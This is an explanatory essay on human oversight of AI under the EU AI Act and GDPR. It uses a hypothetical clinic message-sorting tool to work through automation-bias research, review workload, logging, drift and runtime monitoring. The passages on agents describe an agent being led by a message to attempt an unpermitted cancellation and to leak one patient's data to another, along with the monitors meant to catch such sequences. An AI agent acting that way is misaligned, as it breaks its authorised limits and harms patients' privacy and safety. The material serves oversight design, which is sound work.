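With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux read its wording as a test of whether a human was present in the decision chain, and Article 14 of the AI Act as a test of whether the human oversaw it effectively. A prepared supervisor with a working stop control may therefore protect people better than an employee who approves everything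 without looking.

A design that meets Article 14 may not satisfy Article 22. For example, a hiring tool might reject applicants by default while a well-trained supervisor watches and sometimes steps in. That might meet Article 14, but most of the rejections would still be decisions that no human made. Adding a person at the end of the process may not avoid Article 22 either. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though the score is only an input to somebody else's choice.

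In a small clinic, the nurse who approves the labels may be the only person available to supervise the tool. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles but see a conflict of interest, since the nurse would be judging a process that includes their own approvals. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, or building the system to show where the nurse's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

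Article 14 itself requires human approval for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's view that oversight is by nature corrective, because the check comes before any action. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though these are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

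Recital 73 keeps the burden light. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The most important requirement for the design is that the two people verify each match separately. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%, but the figure stays at 10% if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and simply agrees. The software should therefore hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has submitted theirs. The draft standard has clauses on the independence of reviewers and on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches.

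### The draft standard and the cost of reading

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The free contents list gives the topics but not the requirements under them, and the full text costs at least 105.20 euros. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the document as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market, in any sector. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight, so oversight has since become a separate part.

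The draft begins with the scenarios from the risk analysis and then turns to the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time people have to act before harm occurs. This is minutes or hours for a patient describing a stroke, but may be weeks for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. The contents list names three categories of measure, which differ in how quickly they work: retrospective review, in which people examine what the system has already done; alert-triggered intervention, in which someone acts in response to a signal; and continuous monitoring, in which someone watches throughout.

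Another clause covers cases in which intervening in real time is technically infeasible. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct it, although a person can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. A further clause covers "overload and conflict", and a small calculation shows why overload matters.

If a nurse needs 30 seconds to read a message, reading all 1,800 messages marked routine takes 15 hours a day. If the messages arrive evenly around the clock, each hour brings 75 messages and about 38 minutes of reading, so one nurse on duty at all times can keep up. If they all arrive within ten hours, each hour brings 180 messages and 90 minutes of reading, so the clinic needs two nurses. With only one, the queue grows all day, and the reaction timeframe for a stroke passes while a message about one waits to be read.

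Reading the random tenth proposed in the failure analysis takes an hour and a half a day, and a perfect reader would find a miss about every five days. That is seven and a half hours of reading for each patient found, the same as for the full reading, which takes 15 hours to find two. The sample is also slow to show changes in the tool's error rate, because it should turn up only about six misses a month. A doubling of the miss rate would take roughly a month to stand out from chance.

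The nurse could instead read the 180 messages that the tool came closest to flagging. If half of the misses were among them, the nurse would find one miss a day in the same hour and a half. But the nurse would learn nothing about the other 1,620 messages, including those in which patients play down their symptoms and the tool confidently marks the message as routine. A sensible clinic would divide the time between the two kinds of sample.

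| Design | Nurse time per day | Risks it covers | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approves all 2,000 labels | 16 hours 40 minutes | Missed messages and false alarms, before they take effect | Delay; approval without reading |
| Nurse reads all routine messages on arrival | 15 hours | Missed messages, if the nurse keeps up | Overload at busy times |
| Nurse reads a random tenth | 1.5 hours | Unnoticed rise in the miss rate; new kinds of error | Nine in ten missed patients |
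| Nurse reads the tenth closest to the threshold | 1.5 hours | Borderline misses | Confident misses |
| Alert when daily flags fall outside 160 to 240 | Minutes | Outages and sudden changes | Everyday misses, which never trigger it |

All these figures assume that a nurse who reads an urgent message recognises it, even after hundreds of harmless ones. They also show that the first design makes little commercial sense, because a nurse still reads every message. The tool saves almost no reading and is useful only for putting the messages in order.

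### Why agents strain the design

AI agents increase the time needed for oversight. Suppose the company lets its tool answer the 1,800 routine messages, and each takes five actions, such as looking up a record, checking the calendar and sending a reply. At ten seconds per approval, a person would need 25 hours to approve the day's 9,000 actions, which is longer than it takes to read the messages. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the reason for using an agent.

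They also doubt that the familiar emergency controls would work. Someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic kill-switch, but an agent may meet situations that nobody anticipated. Rolling back requires a safe earlier state, and some actions are irreversible. They think Article 14 naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or undo what it does.

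The objection is weaker against a stop button, since a person can press one for a reason that nobody listed beforehand, and strongest for actions with lasting effects. If the agent books the wrong appointment, the clinic can cancel it, but a patient who has read a reassuring reply may already have decided not to go to hospital. Developers can therefore require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent proposed 40 such actions a day and each took a minute to check, checking them would take 40 minutes a day.

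*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. It also describes a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous actions that affect individuals. The clinic's agent would do all three, since it reads messages from strangers, opens medical records and replies to patients. The company would have to remove one of these or have a person oversee the agent. For example, the agent could draft replies for a nurse to send, so that it no longer acts on its own.

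Another approach has people do most of their work before the agent starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that checking summaries afterwards comes too late. Their example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, always for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern but could not see it from any single refusal.

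Their remedy is a written agenda with four kinds of content, which the clinic could fill in as follows:

- **Purposes:** answer routine questions and book appointments, putting safety before speed.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may book appointments but may not cancel them or advise on medication.
- **Considerations:** patients who write in a second language should not wait longer than others.
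- **Escalation triggers:** the agent hands over to a nurse when a patient mentions a new symptom, or writes for the third time in a day.

The agent then works within these limits, and the clinic inspects the results and revises the agenda for the next round. The agenda includes the third item because no rule about a single booking would protect those patients. Someone has to compare waiting times across many bookings, and will do so only if the agenda lists the concern.

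An agent won't necessarily obey a written agenda, so Baum and colleagues want three kinds of mechanism to enforce it: training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, constraints inside its decision process, and external barriers such as restricted access and automatic monitors. The barriers are the easiest to verify. An agent can't cancel an appointment through a booking-system account that lacks permission to do so, even if a message leads it to try. A concern about fairness is much harder to turn into a permission setting, so the clinic depends on training and inspection for that item.

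The proposal is philosophical and hasn't been tested in a trial, so nobody yet knows how well such agendas would work in a clinic. It also can't replace the controls described earlier. Baum and colleagues present it as a complement to live intervention, with the escalation triggers determining when a person steps in. Treating it as a complement is also the safer reading of Article 14, which requires that people can override the system and stop it while it is running. A provider that relied only on advance limits would not give people the fourth and fifth abilities on the list.

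## Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

A relabelling control or a stop button helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that lawmakers have assumed people can notice such errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), he surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material about particular risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen require that a person keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

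Green finds fault with all three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they often don't. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. American judges trusted risk scores too little, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. Under policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, the overseer is usually expected to understand the algorithm, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

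He thinks better training can't fully solve this because the job is badly designed. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

If overseers can't do the job, requiring them may do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. He would require agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm, and to get public approval, before using it.

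### Who gets the blame

Detroit police once arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the reputation of the technology.

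During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, whose level was misleading. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, and the manufacturer took the blame.

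A nurse who has to click "confirm" under each of the message sorter's labels is in a worse position than those technicians, because the patient's words were on the screen and anyone can say afterwards that the nurse should have read them. The button moves blame from the company to the nurse even if it never prevents an error. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about marketing that uses "human in the loop" to suggest safety without any evidence that the human has an effect.

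Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which limits what his argument implies for developers. His evidence doesn't count against a supervisor who reviews a week's records and has the tool adjusted, and he wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g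 = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
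|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people introduced more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseeing individual decisions gets harder as AI improves, because the overseer is the better judge on fewer tasks.

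Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each step, so some individual figures may be wrong. A large error in the overall result is less likely, because the result agrees with the earlier analysis.

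These averages don't quite measure what a safety engineer needs to know, because accuracy gives the same weight to correcting a wrong answer and changing a right one to a wrong one. If a nurse wrongly marks ten routine messages as urgent but catches one stroke that the machine missed, accuracy falls, yet most clinics would welcome the trade. Developers therefore need separate figures for how many of the machine's errors people catch and how many of its correct answers they make wrong.

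### Professionals with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment, which ran in the summer of 2023. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between them. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

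The participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias, since the participants followed neither AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They often disagreed with the AI, but no more often when it was discriminating, so frequent overrides are not reliable evidence of healthy oversight.

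Participants had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Nobody had given them the specific job of preventing discrimination. The experiment therefore shows that a warning about discriminatory advice and the power to veto it aren't enough when overseers earn more by accepting it, but overseers with clear instructions and neutral pay might do better. Real employers may create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

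In a similar hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people followed simulated AI advice more closely. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Clinicians with wrong advice

Medicine offers clearer tests, because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis and insert errors on purpose. The starkest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.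 Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases, and about 70% consulted the chatbot. Doctors whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version contained none. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

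A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, distinguished this from deference by comparing consultations in which doctors could and could not see an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant ran in all of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of diagnoses matched the error if the doctor could see the suggestion, compared with 38.8% if the doctor could not.

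Many of these cases evidently misled both the doctors and the software. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the study was too small to establish this (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. Its manufacturer took part in the study, and the doctors in the comparison group had no reference materials, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

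The company that makes the message sorter should worry about such shared errors. It trained the tool on few messages from patients who play down their symptoms, and a nurse may well misjudge those messages too. The nurse's review adds much less protection when the nurse and the tool tend to get the same cases wrong.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until moments before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

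The US National Transportation Safety Board issued a preliminary report two months later. As Elish recounts it, the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled it while driving. News coverage at the time suggested that the Volvo's brakes would otherwise have stopped the car. The driver may have been looking at the screen for monitoring the system, or at a phone. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

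Even if the driver was watching a video, Uber had removed an automatic safeguard and relied on one person's attention instead. A failure-mode analysis would have identified a failure of the highest severity with only one, weak means of detection. The weakness was well known. Elish cites research showing that pilots become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that people lose skills when a machine takes over. Google's self-driving project concluded that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and stopped designing cars that would need the driver to take over in difficult moments.

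The nurse who reads messages marked routine has a similar job. Only one in 900 is urgent, so a nurse could finish a shift without seeing an urgent one.

### What an approval rate can show

Companies can easily count how often people accept a machine's proposals, but the rate means little by itself. Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* illustrates the rate's limits with 1,300 assessments of ear images, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis in 499 assessments, and they accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, or 79%.

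The AI was right in 379 of those 395 cases, so the total makes the clinicians look more deferential than they were. They accepted only 16 wrong recommendations and rejected at least 33, the number of cases where they overruled the AI and their final diagnosis was correct. They therefore rejected at least two-thirds of the wrong advice that conflicted with their first answer. They also rejected some good advice, and were right in only 32% of the cases where they overruled the AI.

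The same reasoning applies to coding agents, which write and run software and often ask the user's permission before they act. Suppose a user approves 990 of 1,000 requests, and 20 of the 1,000 would have caused damage. The user's ten refusals stopped at most half of the harmful actions, and perhaps none. A company with an independent count of the harmful requests can therefore use the approval rate to prove that oversight is failing, but not that it is working, because the user may have refused the wrong requests.

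The time users take to approve a command also gives some information about whether they read it. If they typically approve a forty-line command within a second, they haven't read it, but if they take a minute, they may have been reading it or doing something else.

### When people do catch errors

Human overseers do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over when their autonomous car was heading for danger, and the millions of people who have spotted chatbots' factual mistakes. Green concedes that staff who used a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

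Overseers can catch a mistake when it is visible or when they know something the model doesn't. A driver can see the lorry ahead, and a child-welfare worker may know things about a family that aren't in the database. Overseers also need time to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies of clinicians, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

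Scepticism about AI seems to help less than one might expect. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an incorrect AI classification of patients influenced most physicians' treatment decisions, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they believed the system to be.

The message sorter meets these conditions only in part. A nurse may have information the tool lacks, such as that a certain patient never complains. But a missed message is mixed in with 1,800 others and doesn't look wrong.

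### Remedies

One promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. In the ear study, every assessment began with an unaided diagnosis. After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Because the study didn't test the reverse order, these figures can't show how much the order mattered.

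Applying this to the message sorter takes care, because a nurse who opens the pile marked routine already knows what the tool decided. The software could instead mix the daily sample of 180 routine messages with the 200 flagged ones and hide the labels. About one message in ten would then be urgent, which should also help the nurse stay alert. But some flagged patients would wait behind routine messages, so the clinic would need enough staff to keep the queue short.

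Warnings have also worked in trials. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Some doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light summarising how three other AI models rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

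The trial tested the two parts together, so either might have produced most of the effect. The traffic light also makes the doctor depend on more machines. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer. Simpler warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease, found that students adopted less of the AI's bias when they were warned.

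The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. Those gains could also come from people simply accepting more of a good system's advice. Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and call for controlled experiments.

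The evidence for planted test cases and workload limits is weaker, since none of the trials described here tested either. The argument for a workload limit is mostly arithmetic, since no training lets a nurse keep up when messages arrive faster than anyone can read them. Planted cases are worth having even if they don't make anyone more alert, because they show how many errors people catch. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which planted cases also provide.

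### A detection rate for the message sorter

The earlier calculations assumed that a nurse who reads an urgent message always recognises it. The table drops that assumption for the design in which nurses spend 15 hours a day reading all 1,800 routine messages. If nurses read none of them, the clinic misses about 730 urgent messages a year.

| Share of missed messages the nurse catches | Found per day | Still missed per year | Reading time per patient found |
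|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 7.5 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 | 146 | 9.4 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 365 | 15 hours |
| 20% | 0.4 | 584 | 37.5 hours |

The last row is close to what the inexperienced radiologists achieved when the suggestion was wrong. Reading mammograms is different from reading messages, so the table is not a forecast. But it shows that two clinics with the same software, staffing and written procedure could differ by more than 400 missed patients a year.

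A low detection rate also makes the clinic underestimate how many urgent messages the tool misses. A random tenth of the messages the tool marks as routine contains about six urgent ones a month. If the nurse recognises half of them, the clinic finds three, multiplies by ten and concludes that the tool misses 30 a month, when it actually misses about 60. A clinic that knows its nurse's detection rate can correct the estimate by dividing it by that rate.

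To find the rate, the clinic can plant messages. The nurse who caught 28 of 35 planted messages in a week scored 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 90%. Four weeks at the same level would narrow the range to about 73% to 86%. The planted messages should be real past misses with the personal details changed, since invented ones are likely to be too obvious. The clinic should also count false alarms. A nurse who wrongly upgrades 2% of the routine messages adds 36 a day to the urgent pile, and every patient in that pile waits longer.

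### What a developer should have to show

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to be able to oversee a system, but an inspector can more easily check that a company has assigned and trained someone. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, calls these steps a poor proxy for the ability. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

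Green would have agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it, and it makes sense to ask the same of a developer who lists human review as a safeguard. The developer should have to show what share of the product's errors reviewers catch and what share of its correct outputs they wrongly change. It can measure both before release by having nurses review past messages with known outcomes, using the real screen and working at the pace of a busy clinic. The results should separate borderline misses from confident ones, because an average could hide a reviewer who catches only the easy cases. The nurses should also read some messages without the tool, so that the developer can tell whether they miss errors because they defer to the tool or because the messages are hard to judge. The clinic would then repeat the test with its own staff, since the developer can't know how tired they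 are.

We can measure whether overseers catch mistakes only where somebody can establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under the Act also has to protect fundamental rights, and that EU discrimination law relies more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. When an overseer rejects a hiring tool's recommendation, therefore, nobody may be able to say whether that corrected an error. Developers can still run partial tests, such as showing reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, but no such test covers everything a court might consider unfair.

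If a developer could measure how often human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes but hasn't, its failure-mode analysis should assume they catch none. For example, if the only control listed for a failure is "nurse checks the label", that failure's detection score should be the same as if nobody checked.

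## What has to be monitored once the product is in use?

Tests before release show how the tool and its reviewers handled past messages. After release, the patients change, nurses leave and the company ships new versions, so somebody has to keep checking. In runtime monitoring, the product records events, software turns the records into measures, and a measure that crosses a preset line raises an alert. A person then answers the alert and, if necessary, limits the product, returns it to an earlier version or withdraws it. The monitoring fails if any one of these steps fails. For example, even a complete log doesn't protect anyone if the alert goes to an employee who has left the company.

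### What the product records

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically in logs throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The unofficial edition of *Article 12* at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three purposes for these logs. They should help people notice when the system may present a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification", an unplanned change after sale that affects its compliance or intended purpose. They should also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

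The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of product, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Providers of other products have to decide for themselves which events to log.

The German non-profit appliedAI Institute suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and the changes that users make. For the message sorter, the company should also record the model version, the score behind each label and the threshold in use at the time. In the failure analysis, a supervisor raised the threshold to please the nurses. If the log held only the labels, an engineer would see fewer flags that week and could spend days looking for a fault in the model.

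Logs of patient messages are sensitive, so a sensible design stores a reference to each message instead of a second copy of its text, and restricts who can look it up. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short to compare this winter with the last, so the clinic should keep daily totals, which no longer identify anyone, for longer.

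The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026 as a companion to the draft on human oversight that DIN published. It has separate clauses for events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that suggest a substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring and events for the deployer's monitoring. It also relies on the draft risk management standard and calls for "continual reassessment of events to log". A provider would therefore use its failure analysis to work out which record would reveal each hazard. If monitoring turned up a new failure mode, the provider would have to update both its failure analysis and the list of events it logs.

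The European draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the specification and the European one links it to the Act. Only the European standard can give a provider the presumption of conformity, which means that a product following the standard counts as meeting the requirement until someone shows otherwise. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was still at the comment stage.

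### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The quickest thing to monitor is the input, because the company can examine messages as they arrive without knowing which are urgent. Drift is a change after release in the data a system receives, or in how that data relates to the right answer. A common measure of the first kind is the population stability index, which analysts have long used in credit scoring. They divide the inputs into groups, or bins, and compare each group's share now with its share in some earlier period:

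PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has risen or fallen. Suppose the message sorter's patients have become older.

| Age of patient | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
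| 40 to 64 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Analysts conventionally start to worry at 0.1 and treat anything above about 0.25 as a large shift. A value of 0.063 therefore triggers no alert, even though the oldest group has grown by half. If three-quarters of the tool's misses come from that group, misses would rise from two a day to about 2.7, or about 250 more a year.

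The usual warning line also does not adjust for the amount of data. If older patients normally send 400 of 2,000 daily messages, chance alone would keep their count between about 346 and 454, by the same three-standard-deviation rule as the control chart for flags. A day with 600 is far outside those limits. The company should therefore keep a separate chart for each group it has reason to worry about, and use the index as a rough summary of everything else.

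The other kind of drift is a change in the correct response to an input, which no measure of the inputs can detect. For example, when a new infection spreads, a symptom that used to be trivial may become a reason to call an ambulance. The tool would then be wrong about more messages, even though patients could be sending the same mixture of them in the same words.

Output monitoring tracks what the tool produces, such as the number of flags. It is good at catching outages and bad updates but nearly useless for detecting missed messages. If misses doubled from two a day to four, the average number of flags a day would only fall from 200 to 198.

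To check whether the labels are right, the company needs to know what turned out to be wrong with the patients. It gets this information late, and gets less of it for messages that weren't flagged. A nurse who answers a flagged message knows within the hour whether it was urgent, but the clinic may never hear what happened to a patient whose message was labelled routine. Accuracy figures from everyday work therefore cover the flagged messages well but hardly cover the urgent ones that were missed. The clinic can find some of these through its random audit, and others by asking local hospitals which of its patients arrived as emergencies after sending a message.

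### Overrides and sequences of actions

The log should also show what people do with the tool's answers. On an average day, nurses should downgrade about 162 false alarms. If that number fell to 60 while flags stayed at 200, the tool might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped correcting it. The audit covers only messages marked routine, so someone would have to reread a sample of the flagged ones to find out which. The company should also count upgrades and downgrades separately, because a rise in corrections from "routine" to "urgent" is a safety signal that would be hard to see in a total that included 162 daily downgrades.

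AI agents' actions also have to be monitored in combination, because a series of permitted actions can have a result that nobody permitted. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes two agents in one firm, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to message the trading desk. Neither action breaks a rule on its own, but together they cause a breach if information from the documents ends up in the messages. The clinic's agent could cause a similar breach by opening one patient's record and then including information from it in a reply to another patient. A monitor that only checked each action against a list of permissions would not detect either breach.

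To catch this, the log has to record where the content of each reply came from. The monitor can then block any reply that uses a record belonging to someone other than the recipient. It can also watch for sequences of actions that suggest trouble, such as repeated attempts at a forbidden action, a task that takes 50 steps instead of five, or a cancellation that no patient requested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's foundational task. Without this inventory, nobody can tell which sequences are abnormal.

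The paper also argues that high-risk agents "with untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent that stores memories of past tasks may change its behavior over time even if the company releases nothing new. If the company can't trace the change, it can't tell whether the agent's behavior is still within what it originally assessed.

### How long a rise in errors stays hidden

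Suppose the tool's miss rate doubles on the first day of a month, from two urgent messages a day to four. The clinic's nurse reads a random tenth of the routine messages, and we assume for now that the nurse recognises every urgent one. Over 30 days, the nurse would find an average of about 12 misses instead of about six. The actual count varies by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution.

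The clinic has to choose how many missed urgent messages the audit must find in a month to set off the alarm. If it chooses 11, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 4% of normal months, or about once every two years. The alarm has about a 65% chance of catching the doubling at the end of the first month. By then the tool will have missed about 120 urgent messages, 60 more than usual, and the audit will have found only about 12 of them. There is also a 12% chance that two months will pass without an alarm, with about 240 messages missed.

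| Audit | Misses found in a normal month | Misses found after a doubling | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal month | Doubling caught in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 6 | 12 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| One in ten | 6 | 12 | 9 | 15% | 84% |
| One in five | 12 | 24 | 19 | 4% | 87% |
| One in ten, nurse recognises half | 3 | 6 | 11 | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| One in ten, nurse recognises half | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3% | 39% |

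Lowering the alarm threshold to nine catches more but produces nearly two false alarms a year, and staff who investigate enough of those may stop taking the alarm seriously. Doubling the audit works better but adds an hour and a half of reading a day.

The fourth row is worrying because a clinic that set its alarm assuming a perfect reader, but whose nurse recognises half of the urgent messages, would catch a doubling only 4% of the time. With a written procedure, a daily audit and an alarm that almost never sounds, the clinic might well assume that nothing was wrong. It would learn of the problem from the planted test messages.

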